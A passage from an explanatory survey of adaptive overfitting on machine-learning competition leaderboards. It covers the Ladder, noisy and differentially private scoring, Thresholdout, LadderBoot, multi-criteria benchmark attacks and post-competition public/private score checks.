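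Adaptive questions are much harder to answer accurately. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient method can stay accurate for more than about n³ of them. They mention data science competitions as an extreme example of adaptivity. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n². Dwork and colleagues had already found an efficient method that handles roughly n² questions, so almost no room for improvement remains.

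A method is efficient here if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n and of the size of an example. Both results also assume that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them.

Each proof describes an attacker who works out which hidden examples the method holds. She uses a fingerprinting code, a technique for tracing pirated films. A studio puts a different pattern of watermarks in each customer's copy, chosen so that even if several customers mix their copies, the studio can still identify one of them from the result. In the attack, the hidden examples correspond to the pirates, and the method's answers to the pirated film. After identifying an example, the attacker removes it from her later questions, so the method has to answer them from the examples that remain.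 Eventually so few remain that she can ask a question the method gets badly wrong.

Hardt and Ullman's attacker starts a new code for each example, which takes about n² questions each time. Steinke and Ullman use a single interactive code that catches the pirates one after another, as a broadcaster could cancel each traced subscriber's access before the next episode. The proofs need one-way functions because they use encryption to prevent the method from extracting information about the source of the data from the questions themselves.

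The results apply only when examples can differ in very many ways, as photographs easily can. Ten yes/no features allow only 1,024 kinds of example, and a sample of many thousands would represent them all well. The attacker also knows the distribution the examples come from, which no real entrant does.

For 4,000 public examples, n² is 16 million, far more submissions than any competition receives, so the theorems don't rule out accurate scores in practice. But the known guarantees are weak even at realistic numbers of submissions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) gives the best known error for k submissions, where k is at most n, as k^(1/4)/√n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 1,000 submissions on 4,000 examples, that is about 9 percentage points.

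### Leaderboard error

The "leaderboard principle" in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) is that a researcher cares only whether a model has improved on the previous best. If so, a leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best entry so far, and no score for the others.

Leaderboard error expresses this goal as a formula. Let aᵢ be the true accuracy of the i-th submission and Rₜ the score shown after the t-th. Then

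leaderboard error = the largest value, over all t from 1 to k, of |max(a₁, …, aₜ) − Rₜ|

Suppose an entrant's best program has a true accuracy of 80%, and she then submits one with 76%. A leaderboard that still shows 80% correctly shows her best accuracy, although it reveals nothing about the new program. A method that had to estimate every program's accuracy would have to report something close to 76%. The hardness results don't apply to the Ladder because it can withhold that estimate.

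### How the Ladder works

Before the competition, the organiser chooses a step size η, such as 0.01. For each submission, the Ladder does the following:

1. It computes the submission's accuracy on the public set.
2. It compares this accuracy with the score now on display plus η.
3. If the new accuracy is higher, it rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and displays the result.
4. Otherwise, it leaves the old score on display.

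The first submission always gets a score. Here are six submissions on 4,000 public examples with a step of 0.01.

| Submission | Accuracy on the public set | Accuracy it has to exceed | Score the entrant sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7415 | – | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.7485 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.7560 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.7655 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.7390 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.7715 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

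The second submission has 28 more correct answers than the first, but the entrant sees no change. The fourth and fifth look the same to her, even though the fourth has 106 more correct answers than the fifth. She may also find it unfair that the fourth showed no improvement, since it was almost a full percentage point better than the third. Rounding had raised the third score from 0.756 to 0.76, so the next one had to exceed 0.77.

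Zheng noticed that the margin in step 2 and the rounding in step 3 of the Ladder each require a clear improvement. The simplified version drops the margin and shows the best score so far, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. A submission then raises the displayed score if it is at least about half a step above it. For the six submissions, the displayed scores would be 0.74, 0.75, 0.76, 0.77, 0.77 and 0.77. This version is easier to explain to entrants and has one less condition that a programmer could implement incorrectly.

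### Why it limits overfitting

The displayed score never falls, and it rises by at least η each time it changes. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so if η is 0.01, the score can rise at most 100 times, however many submissions the entrant makes.

A competitor's next submission depends on her strategy and the scores she has seen so far. Under the Ladder, the score usually stays the same, so anyone who knew her strategy could reconstruct all her submissions from a short list of when the score rose and to what value. With 1,000 submissions and a step of 0.01, about 10¹⁴⁵ different score histories could precede a submission, compared with about 10³⁶⁰⁰ on a leaderboard that shows exact scores on 4,000 examples.

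Each possible history leads to one submission, which is fixed before anyone draws the hidden examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. The union bound then covers all the possible submissions, including the ones the entrant actually makes. The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of histories, and the Ladder makes this logarithm about 25 times smaller.

A larger step allows fewer histories, but it also makes the displayed score less precise. The sampling part of the error is roughly √(log k / (ηn)), and rounding and the margin add an error of about η. Making the two parts equal gives a step, and a total error, of about the cube root of log k / n. With the exact logarithmic factor, Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard error is at most on the order of

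(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

They also prove that no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than √(log k / n), even when the entries are fixed in advance. Halving the error takes eight times as many examples under the Ladder's bound, but only four times as many under the lower bound.

Hardt later reduced the gap by adding random noise to the comparison and to the displayed score. The error of this "Shaky Ladder" falls roughly in proportion to n^(−0.4), so halving it takes five to six times as many examples. He also proved that any leaderboard whose displayed scores stay close to the real public scores, as the original Ladder's do, cannot improve on n^(−1/3). Improving on n^(−0.4) would produce a better method for the general problem of answering every adaptive question, on which researchers had made no progress for years. Hardt nevertheless conjectures that n^(−1/2) is achievable.

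### What the guarantee means for a real public set

These rates leave out constants, which matter a great deal at the size of an ordinary competition. Zheng's theorem includes them. For the simplified Ladder and an entrant with one account, the chance that the displayed score is ever off by more than η is at most

exp(−η²n/2 + (1/η + 1) ln(2k) + 1)

Setting this to 5% and solving for η gives the table. The last column shows the usual margin for entries that don't depend on any scores.

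| Public examples (n) | Guaranteed error with 1,000 submissions | Margin for 1,000 entries fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 17 points | 3.6 points |
| 40,000 | 7.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 points | 0.2 points |

In this theorem, η is both the error and the step size. A leaderboard with 4,000 examples would have to show scores in steps of 17 points for the proof to cover it, so a program with 70% accuracy and one with 75% would usually look the same. Blum and Hardt's original formula gives a larger error, about 22 points. Both bounds are larger than the error from the simple boosting attack, which with 1,000 submissions inflates a full-disclosure score on 4,000 examples by about 11 points.

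The guarantee weakens only slightly as the number of submissions grows. With 4,000 examples, going from 1,000 to 100,000 submissions raises the error bound from 17 points to 20. By contrast, a boosting attack with 100,000 submissions would recover nearly every public answer from a full-disclosure leaderboard.

Zheng estimates that limiting the error to one point takes about a million examples, which is "not possible in most competitions". That estimate leaves out the formula's constants, which raise the number to about 15 million for 1,000 submissions. Zheng also asks whether an organiser with that much data should instead give it to entrants for training.

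A worst-case bound can be much too pessimistic, and Zheng knew of no attack that came close to reaching this bound. An organiser with a few thousand examples can reasonably choose a step of half a point or a point, but only experiments can justify that choice.

### A version without a step size

The right step depends on how similar the entries are, which an organiser can't know in advance. Blum and Hardt therefore propose a version that sets the step automatically. It compares each new submission with the current best, example by example, and calculates the standard error of the difference between their scores. If the new score is higher by more than one standard error, it displays that score, rounded to the nearest 1/n.

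This is a paired t-test. Suppose two entries are scored on 4,000 examples. If one entry is right and the other wrong on 10% of the examples, the new entry has to be 0.5 percentage points better. If this happens on only 1% of them, 0.16 points is enough. Small changes to a program therefore need a smaller improvement, which suits the late stage of a competition.

Blum and Hardt call their use of the test "primarily heuristic". The test corresponds to a significance level of about 0.15, so a change that makes no real difference passes roughly one time in six. The usual theory also assumes that an entry is independent of the hidden examples, which may no longer be true after the first score. The leaderboard repeats the test for every submission without correcting for the number of tests.

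Zheng found a way to exploit this version. The attacker submits a list in which half of the answers are "yes" and half are "no", then swaps one "yes" with one "no" and submits again. If both answers were wrong before, both are now right, and the score rises by 2/n. Because the two lists differ on only two examples, the standard error is only 1.4/n, so the leaderboard shows the new score and she keeps the swap. On 4,000 public examples, trying 200 swaps would gain her about 100 correct answers, or 2.5 points. With a fixed step of one point, the leaderboard would not have shown any of these gains.

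The attack is weaker if the public examples are hidden among private ones, because a swap then counts in full only if both examples are public. When a third of the examples are public, both are public in about one random swap in nine, and the gain from 200 swaps drops to about 0.3 points.

### The Ladder under the boosting attack

In Blum and Hardt's simulated competition, the version without a step size withstood a boosting attack adapted to it. The Ladder doesn't reveal which random submissions scored above 50%, so the attacker combined only those that had raised the displayed score.

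The attack fails because new records soon become rare. Among 1,000 random submissions, only about seven or eight on average beat all earlier ones, and the margin reduces that number further. The attacker therefore has only a few submissions to combine, whereas she would have about 500 with a full-disclosure leaderboard. Zheng repeated the experiment with 1,000 labels and a fixed step, and the attack again failed against the Ladder.

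Hardt found a better attack, which continues to produce feedback over many submissions. Suppose an attacker is certain of the answers to 800 of the 4,000 public examples because they are easy. She first gets all 800 wrong on purpose. In each later submission she corrects another 40 of them, which adds one point, and guesses the remaining 3,200 at random. With a step of 0.01, her score is always near the bar, so she learns something from the display about each new set of guesses. She can do this about 20 times before she runs out of easy examples. Combining 20 informative submissions would inflate her final score by about 2 points, so the Ladder still limits the damage. Hardt notes that the version without a step size reveals more and does worse against this attack.

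### Replaying a Kaggle competition

A leaderboard that resists attacks could still be useless if it hid the differences between honest teams. To check for this, Blum and Hardt obtained the submission files from Kaggle's Photo Quality competition. They processed 1,785 of the 1,830 submissions and recalculated both leaderboards with the version without a step size.

The rankings barely changed. On the private leaderboard, the only change in the top ten was that the sixth- and eighth-place entries swapped positions. On the public leaderboard, the fifth-place entry dropped to seventh, and the two behind it each moved up one.

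To check whether differences of this size were meaningful, Blum and Hardt used the 8,400 private examples to test whether the first entry on the public leaderboard was really better than each of the next nine. After a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter to allow for the number of tests, only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the first. The Ladder's changes to the public top ten therefore involved only entries that did not differ significantly from the leader on the private data. This evidence is indirect, because the tests compared each entry with the leader and not with its neighbours.

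They also split the private set into random halves 20 times and recalculated the scores. The scores varied a lot compared with the differences between entries. However, the scores of the top 50 entries mostly rose and fell together, probably because those entries made the same mistakes.

The replay shows that the Ladder would have ranked these submissions in almost the same order as Kaggle did. It can't show how the competition would have gone under the Ladder, because the teams had seen all their scores while preparing the submissions. With less feedback, they might have tried different things or given up earlier. The competition also had little overfitting, so the Ladder had little to correct. Blum and Hardt ask whether requiring a clear improvement would encourage better submissions, a question only a live competition could answer.

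### Practical objections

Entrants are likely to object most to seeing no new score when a submission fails to improve clearly on their best. They cannot tell a submission that falls just short of the required improvement from one with its answers in the wrong order. If every score were shown, they would notice the ordering mistake immediately. An organiser could add a warning for submissions that score far below the entrant's best, though this would reveal slightly more information.

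The Ladder also hides some real progress. Suppose the displayed score is correct, a new program is truly one point better, and on 10% of 4,000 examples one program is right and the other wrong. With a step of one point, the entrant has about a 50% chance of seeing a new score. With the self-adjusting step, the chance is about 84%. That step gives a true improvement of 0.2 points about a 27% chance of producing a new score, compared with 16% for a change that brings no true improvement. Entrants would therefore still have to judge small changes by local validation, as they should even when shown exact scores on so few examples.

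A fixed step also produces ties. With a step of one point, dozens of teams might share the top score. Ties block the attack in which someone uses two accounts to learn answers from exact ranks. But they will frustrate entrants who want to know their position, and they might reduce the extra effort that Lemus and Marshall attribute to seeing rivals' scores.

People with several accounts are a more serious problem. The guarantee covers a single displayed score, but a competition has to rank many teams. The simpler of Blum and Hardt's two solutions runs a separate Ladder for each team, which works only if nobody has several accounts. Each new account starts without a previous best, so its first submission always gets a score. Zheng proves that with M accounts per person the error is at most on the order of (M log k / n)^(1/3). With ten accounts, the guaranteed error for 1,000 submissions on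 4,000 examples doubles from 17 to 34 points. An attacker who opens a new account for every submission sees every score.

Shared notebooks can have a similar effect without cheating, since an entrant who reads ten other teams' notebooks also learns from the Ladder scores those teams received.

Blum and Hardt's second option runs one Ladder for each rank. The leaderboard places a new submission by comparing it with the score at each rank, starting from the top. An entrant therefore can't get a fresh start by opening another account. This protects better against cheating, but it is harder to explain because a team's position depends on margins over its rivals as well as over its own earlier entries.

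When Blum and Hardt published the Ladder in 2015, nobody had used it in a real competition, and its adoption has been limited since. This is understandable, because a private set already protects the final ranking, so the Ladder mainly improves a leaderboard that doesn't decide who wins. Roelofs and colleagues also found little overfitting, so an organiser who used the Ladder would visibly inconvenience every entrant to prevent a problem that may not occur.

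The Ladder makes more sense when the public score itself has consequences, for example when it decides who qualifies for the final or when there is no private set. Zheng recommends combining the Ladder with daily submission limits and a ban on multiple accounts. The Ladder alone is not enough for very small data sets. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) calls it simple and a real improvement on full disclosure, but the paper's simulations with small samples still show clear overfitting.

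## Adding noise to scores, and reporting several scores at once

The Ladder reveals fewer scores, but each one it shows is still close to the real public score. An organiser can also add a small random number to every score. If an entrant's score then rises a little, she can't tell whether her program matched more of the hidden answers or the random number was higher.

### How much noise it takes

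Suppose an organiser scores submissions on 4,000 public yes/no examples and adds noise to every accuracy score. An attacker submits 400 lists of random answers and combines them in a vote weighted by their noisy scores. The last column of the table is about two honest programs, one of which is truly one point better. On 10% of the examples, exactly one of the two programs is right.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Attacker's expected public accuracy | Chance that the better honest program scores higher |
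|---|---|---|
| No noise | 62.4% | 98% |
| 0.8 points | 58.8% | 79% |
| 2 points | 54.6% | 64% |
| 5 points | 52.0% | 56% |

The scores of random submissions already vary by about 0.8 points through chance. Adding noise of the same size removes less than a third of the attacker's false gain, because much of the noise cancels out over 400 submissions. An honest entrant comparing two scores cannot average the noise out in this way, so it hurts her more. In the leukaemia challenge, Noren and colleagues drew a random selection of patients each week, which also added noise to the scores.

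### Differential privacy

The theory behind noisy scores comes from differential privacy, a definition that computer scientists developed to protect individuals in published statistics. Take two data sets, S and S′, that differ in a single example. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

P[M(S) in O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(S′) in O] + δ

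With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, swapping one example changes the probability of any output by about 10% at most.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues use this property to prevent overfitting. Suppose an entrant sees only differentially private scores, and the programs she ends up with are on average 80% accurate on new examples. If the organiser had swapped one hidden example for a new one, the entrant would have built any given program with almost the same probability. Her program therefore can't be much more accurate on the hidden examples than on new ones. With δ = 0, its expected public accuracy is at most e^ε × 80%, or 80.8% for ε = 0.01, however she uses the scores.

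One of n examples can change an accuracy score by at most 1/n, so a moderate amount of noise hides its influence. The noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and falls off exponentially on both sides. Noise with scale σ gives ε = 1/(σn) for a single score. For 4,000 examples and a scale of one percentage point, ε is 0.025.

These values add up as the organiser returns more scores. After 200 scores, ε is 5, and the guarantee is too weak to be useful because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. A tighter calculation, with δ at one in a million, still gives an ε of about 2. A method that adds noise to every score therefore quickly loses its protection.

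### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout to use the holdout set only when the training data are misleading. The organiser chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. For each program, Thresholdout does the following:

1. It computes the program's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It checks whether the two scores differ by more than T. Laplace noise of scale 2σ in the threshold and 4σ in the comparison blurs this check.
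3. If the difference is small, it returns the training score.
4. If the difference is large, it returns the holdout score with Laplace noise of scale σ. It then lowers the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 0.04. If a program has 81% accuracy on the training set and 80% on the holdout set, its maker will usually get back 81%. She already knew that figure, so she learns only that the two scores are close. If a program has 95% accuracy on the training set and 80% on the holdout set, its maker gets back roughly 80%, and the budget goes down.

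Dwork and colleagues tested the method on data with no signal. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 random features, and the labels were coin tosses, so no program could be expected to exceed 50% on new data. A simulated analyst selected features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least 0.01 in each. Of these, the 500 with the strongest training correlations then voted on each label. With an ordinary holdout set, the program scored about 63% on both sets, so comparing the two scores would not have revealed the overfitting.

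This figure follows from the arithmetic of the boosting attack. Chance correlations on 10,000 examples have a standard deviation of 0.01, and those above the cut-off average about 0.015. With 500 features above the cut-off, the correct answer leads the vote by about 0.34 standard deviations, which corresponds to an accuracy of 63%.

Thresholdout prevented this. A useless feature's training and holdout correlations typically differ by only about 0.014, so the analyst nearly always gets the training value back and learns almost nothing about the holdout set. By the same arithmetic, her finished program should score about 70% on the training data, but it scores close to 50% on the holdout set. Because this difference is so large, Thresholdout returns the holdout score.

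In theory, the number of programs it can check grows exponentially with n, as long as the number that overfit the training data grows more slowly than n². But the constants are again large. To guarantee 200 scores within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, when fewer than ten programs are expected to overfit, the theorem requires about 60 million hidden examples.

Thresholdout also needs some changes before it suits a competition. Many modern programs fit their training data almost perfectly, so the gap between training and holdout scores would exceed the threshold on nearly every submission and use up the budget. Dwork and colleagues point out that the guarantee still holds if any other estimate replaces the training score. An entrant could submit her cross-validation score with her predictions, and the leaderboard would show either that score or a corrected one. Each team would need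 its own budget, since one careless team could use up a shared one.

SparseValidate, a simpler method from the same paper, returns only yes or no. An entrant might ask whether her public score differs from her own estimate by more than a set tolerance. Only a "yes" counts against the budget. The guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers, an argument that Blum and Hardt later used for the Ladder. For m questions, n examples and a tolerance of τ, the budget can be as high as τ²n / ln m. With 200 questions and a tolerance of 5 points, this allows one "yes" on 4,000 examples and 18 on 40,000. Those numbers are realistic for a competition, but an entrant whose estimate is wrong doesn't learn by how much.

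### How step-forward selection defeats the Ladder

Medical competitions often have only a hundred or so hidden examples. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, by researchers involved in the DREAM challenges, describes an attack that works against the Ladder on such small samples. The attack uses step-forward feature selection, an ordinary model-building method. In each round, the analyst tries adding each remaining feature and keeps the one that improves the score most.

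The simulation used 120 samples, divided into thirds, and 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome. After ten rounds of selection by leaderboard score, the Ladder showed an error of about 0.4, while the true error was about 1.

Unlike the boosting attack, step-forward selection requires knowing only which submission was best in each round, and the Ladder reveals this by showing a new score. Requiring a clear improvement doesn't help much when the sample is small. With 40 public examples, the correlation between a useless feature and the outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.16. The strongest of 1,000 such correlations is typically about 0.5, enough to account for a quarter of the variation in the public answers. An improvement that large easily passes a test designed to stop typical chance gains.

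Trying every remaining feature in each of ten rounds takes 9,955 submissions, far more than most organisers would allow. But a smaller search is also harmful, because the strongest of only 30 useless features typically has a correlation of about 0.35 with the outcome on 40 examples.

### LadderBoot

The same paper proposes a noisy version of the Ladder called LadderBoot. It uses the bootstrap, a statistical method that draws new samples from the existing one. To resample 40 examples, a computer draws 40 times at random and puts each example back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. LadderBoot then works as follows:

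1. It scores the new submission and the entrant's previous best on many resamples.
2. If the new submission is clearly better, it becomes the entrant's new best.
3. The leaderboard shows the average score of the entrant's best submission over a small number b of resamples.

The comparison works for any kind of score, including correlations and AUC, because it doesn't need a formula for the standard error. DREAM organisers express the result as a Bayes factor, K, which is the number of resamples in which the new submission wins divided by the number in which it loses. A threshold of K = 3 therefore requires the new submission to win in more than three quarters of resamples. This corresponds to a lead of about 0.67 standard errors, compared with the one standard error required by Blum and Hardt's self-adjusting Ladder. A change that makes no real difference would pass about a quarter of the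 time, so the noise in the displayed score has to provide much of the protection.

Averaging over b resamples adds noise of about 1/√b standard errors. For a mean squared error of 1 on 40 examples, that is about 0.07 with ten resamples and 0.007 with 1,000. By a rough calculation, the best of 1,000 useless features lowers the public error by about 0.15 in the first round, purely by chance. With ten resamples, the most favorable of 1,000 noise values lowers the displayed error by more than 0.2, so an entrant who picks the feature with the best displayed score will be choosing mostly on noise. With 1,000 resamples, the added noise is too small to mislead her.

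In the paper's simulations, which used 10, 100 and 1,000 resamples, LadderBoot resisted the attack better than the Ladder did, and fewer resamples gave more protection. Sage Bionetworks, the non-profit that runs the Synapse platform, offers software for the method with a default of ten resamples and a Bayes factor threshold of 3. According to the documentation, more resamples give a more accurate score but may allow more overfitting.

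The same noise also makes feedback less precise for honest entrants. With 100 hidden examples and an accuracy of 80%, ten resamples add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points to each displayed score. For the difference between two scores, the standard deviation of this added noise is about 1.8 points, on top of ordinary sampling error. An entrant who compares two programs by their displayed scores may therefore choose the worse one.

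Ordinary sampling error already causes bad choices of this kind. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed a large collection of hyperparameter searches. Among searches that had at some point found a noticeably better configuration than their first, following the validation score did no harm in about 60% of cases, but in about 10% it led to a final choice that was worse on new data than the first configuration. The risk was especially high for small data sets, which are also the ones where an organiser might consider adding noise.

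An organiser also has to decide when to draw new noise. If every submission gets new resamples, an entrant can submit the same file ten times and average the results. A fixed random seed, which the software from Sage Bionetworks sets by default, prevents this. But all submissions then get the same resamples, so the displayed score is an exact score on a public set in which some examples count slightly more than others. Entrants can overfit that set almost as easily as the original one. The organiser could instead derive the seed from the contents of each file, so that only identical files get the same noise. An entrant could still get new noise by changing one answer each time, so a submission limit is still necessary.

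### Daily feedback in the kinase challenge

A DREAM challenge on drug discovery used a modified LadderBoot with real entrants. Teams predicted how strongly chemical compounds bind to kinases, a family of proteins that many cancer drugs block. The challenge had three stages (Cichońska, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2021, *Crowdsourced mapping of unexplored target space of kinase inhibitors*).

In Round 1, each team could submit three predictions for 430 measurements on 70 compounds. Round 2 allowed two submissions per team and began six months later, once laboratories had produced 394 new measurements on 25 other compounds. Between these rounds, Round 1b let teams submit once a day for 60 days, evidently on the Round 1 measurements. With 430 yes/no answers and full disclosure, a simple boosting attack with 60 submissions would gain about 8 points.

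The organisers used LadderBoot only in Round 1b. Their software compared each new prediction with the team's earlier one on 10,000 resamples and returned an updated score only if the Bayes factor was above 3.

Scores were significantly higher in Round 2 than in Round 1. But the organisers had scored a baseline program in both rounds, and it showed that the new measurements were slightly easier to predict. The 20 teams that took part in both rounds also improved, but their overall improvement was no longer significant after comparison with the baseline. A few teams made considerable progress.

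Two months of daily submissions therefore didn't produce a clear general improvement on new compounds. The strict display may have been one reason, since it hid small gains. But these results can't show how well LadderBoot prevented overfitting. To measure that, the organisers would have to score the Round 1b entries on both the old measurements and new ones of the same kind, then compare the drop in performance with the drop under an ordinary leaderboard.

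Cichońska and colleagues based the final ranking on the new Round 2 data, so it didn't depend on LadderBoot. They used the same Bayes factor there to avoid reading too much into small differences. Any submission with a Bayes factor of 3 or less relative to the leader counted as tied with it, and a separate measure broke the tie.

### Why several scores reveal more

Many leaderboards show several numbers for each entry, often one per task. Suppose an organiser divides 4,000 yes/no examples into ten tasks of 400 and shows an accuracy for each. An attacker can then use the same submissions to run ten attacks, each against only 400 examples. By combining 40 random submissions, weighted by their task scores, she reaches an overall public accuracy of about 62%. If she saw only the overall score, she would reach 54% with 40 submissions and would need 400 to reach 62%.

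If a competition reports a separate score for each of several equally sized tasks, the organiser can divide the planned submission limit by the number of tasks. For example, if 200 submissions are acceptable with one overall score, only 20 are acceptable with ten task scores. This rule doesn't apply to several measures computed on the same examples, such as accuracy and AUC, because they partly repeat the same information.

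Showing only clear improvements helps less when there are several criteria. Allouah and Duchi study leaderboards where users choose the weight of each criterion. They illustrate the problem with three entries and two criteria, where lower values are better.

| Entry, in order of submission | Error on criterion 1 | Error on criterion 2 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
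| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the leaderboard ranks entries only by average error, B overtakes A and C sets no record, so the Ladder would reveal nothing new about C. But for a user who cares only about criterion 2, C takes the lead with an error of 0.1, compared with 0.4 for B. To serve that user, the leaderboard has to show an accurate score for C. Each of the three entries is the best so far under some choice of weights.

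The number of entries that can take the lead in this way, each by a clear margin, grows exponentially with the number of criteria. An attacker can design her entries so that each one leads under a particular weighting, and add a different random guess to each. She then learns from each new leading score how well that entry's guess matched the hidden answers.

Allouah and Duchi prove how many hidden examples an organiser needs to report the best score accurately under every weighting of the criteria, given k submissions and a fixed margin of error. If the number of criteria is fixed, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to log k, as it does for entries fixed in advance. If the number of criteria is at least some constant times log k, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to √k. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

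The √k growth remains even if the leaderboard hides the scores and names only the leader under each weighting. Restricting the weightings helps. If users can rank entries by only one criterion at a time, the number of possible new leaders grows linearly with the number of criteria instead of exponentially.

In a simulation with 2,000 hidden examples, 36 criteria were enough for each of 4,095 random entries to rank first under its own weighting. The resulting leaderboard error was more than four times as large as with a single score.

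### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also compared the two kinds of feedback on real benchmarks, using their attack that randomly mixes the answers of two language models. With single-score feedback, the attacker saw an entry's overall score only if it set a new record. With task feedback, the attacker saw all of an entry's task scores unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

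The gap in the table is the largest difference, during an attack, between the best score shown and the best performance on questions the researchers held back. Each figure is the value that the gap exceeded in 10% of the 250 trials. A false winner is a final entry that ranks first on the reused questions but not on the held-back questions.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Gap, single score | Gap, task scores | False winners, single score | False winners, task scores |
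|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 0.8% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |
| Average | – | 4.1 points | 8.4 points | 49% | 95% |

The difference is clearest on HELM Lite. With task feedback, the attacker saw the scores of about 13,000 random mixtures per trial. With single-score feedback, she saw almost none, because practically no mixture set a record. The 2.0-point gap with single-score feedback must therefore come almost entirely from ordinary sampling error, so not all of the gap on the other benchmarks is due to the attack either.

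The single-score figures are also lower than they would be on most real leaderboards, which show every score and not just new records. Requiring a minimum improvement reduced false winners for both kinds of feedback, but more for single scores. With a half-point minimum on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8% for single scores but only to 67% for task scores. Larger minimums reduced false winners further but could also hide real progress.

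These attacks used thousands of random mixtures, which no ordinary developer would submit. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in normal development. To find out, researchers would have to trace which task comparisons influenced later models and check whether the resulting gains persist on new questions. A developer who sees a weak result in mathematics and collects better training data may make gains that persist. The risk that they will not persist is greater if she tries many small variations and keeps any that raise a task score.

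### Choosing what to display

For most competitions, one overall score is enough while entries are open. A 2022 DREAM challenge, described in *A community effort to optimize sequence-based deep learning models of gene regulation*, came close to this. Teams predicted how strongly DNA sequences called promoters switch on a gene. The organisers showed four overall measures but hid the results for particular groups of promoters. Teams could submit up to 20 predictions a week for about six weeks, or roughly 120 in total. The leaderboard used 13% of the test data, and the organisers kept the other 87% for the final evaluation. Public scores still rose every week, so teams evidently found the limited feedback useful, although some of the rise may have come from overfitting.

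Entrants need detailed results to find out where their programs fail. The organiser can give them a labelled validation set with the same tasks or groups, so that they can calculate any breakdown they like without using the hidden answers. If users of the results care about several criteria, announcing a few fixed rankings in advance is safer than letting everyone choose their own weights during the competition.

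A submission limit usually protects better than noise. On 4,000 public examples, cutting the limit from 400 submissions to 100 halves the attacker's false gain and leaves each score as informative as before. To halve the gain with noise instead, the organiser would have to add about 1.4 points of it to every score. The better of two programs that differ by one point would then score higher only 69% of the time, instead of 98%. Noise is worth considering mainly when the organiser can't enforce a limit, for example because entrants can easily open new accounts.

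After the final deadline, the organiser can publish exact scores and full breakdowns, since no one can use them to change an entry. But if the competition will reuse the same hidden data the following year, teams could use what they learn from those results in the next round.

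## Checking a finished competition for overfitting

When a competition ends, the organiser can check whether the safeguards worked by comparing each entry's public and private scores. Entrants could react only to the public scores, so a gap between the two may be a sign of adaptive overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues developed a procedure for this comparison and applied it to 120 Kaggle competitions.

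### The procedure

1. Plot every entry as a point, with its public score on the horizontal axis and its private score on the vertical axis. Entries with equal scores lie on the diagonal.
2. Make the same plot for only the top 10% of entries by public score. These have the most influence on the result and are probably the most adapted to the public set.
3. For each entry, calculate how often a random division of the hidden data would produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

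In the first plot, widespread overfitting would show up as public scores that keep rising while private scores level off. If all points, including teams' first entries, lie off the diagonal by about the same amount, one test set probably happened to be easier. A wide but symmetric scatter suggests that the test sets are small.

To illustrate the third step, suppose the hidden data consist of 4,000 public and 6,000 private examples, and an entry gets 2,000 of the 10,000 wrong, 760 in the public set and 1,240 in the private set. Its accuracy is then 81.0% on the public set and 79.3% on the private set, a gap of 1.7 percentage points.

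Now suppose the organiser shuffles the 10,000 examples and divides them again. On average, 800 of the mistakes would fall in the public set. For an entry with overall accuracy p, the gap between the two accuracies varies from one random split to the next with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) × (1/n_public + 1/n_private))

which is 0.82 points here. The real gap is 2.04 times as large, and a random split produces a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 4% of the time. This is the entry's p-value.

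A p-value of 0.04 for one entry means little, because about 4 in 100 entries would have one that low by chance. Roelofs and colleagues look at the p-values of all entries together, which would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if only chance were involved. The researchers also plot the p-values of each team's first entry separately, since a first entry can't have adapted to the team's own scores.

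This comparison is stricter than it looks, for two reasons. First, it treats each entry as if it had its own random split, but a competition has only one. If 500 teams submit nearly the same program and the public set happens to suit it, all 500 will have low p-values. Second, the top 10% owe their places partly to luck on the public set. If all entries were equally good, with 80% accuracy and independent errors, and the public set had 4,000 examples, the top 10% would score on average 1.1 points above their true accuracy without any adaptation.

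An organiser who has kept the submitted answers can allow for both the similarity between entries and the selection of the top 10%. The organiser randomly re-splits the hidden examples 1,000 times, using the same new split for all entries each time. After each re-split, the organiser picks the top 10% again and calculates their average gap. If the real average gap is larger than 950 of these 1,000 gaps, neither similarity nor selection is a likely explanation. Roelofs and colleagues could not do this because Kaggle's published data contain only total scores.

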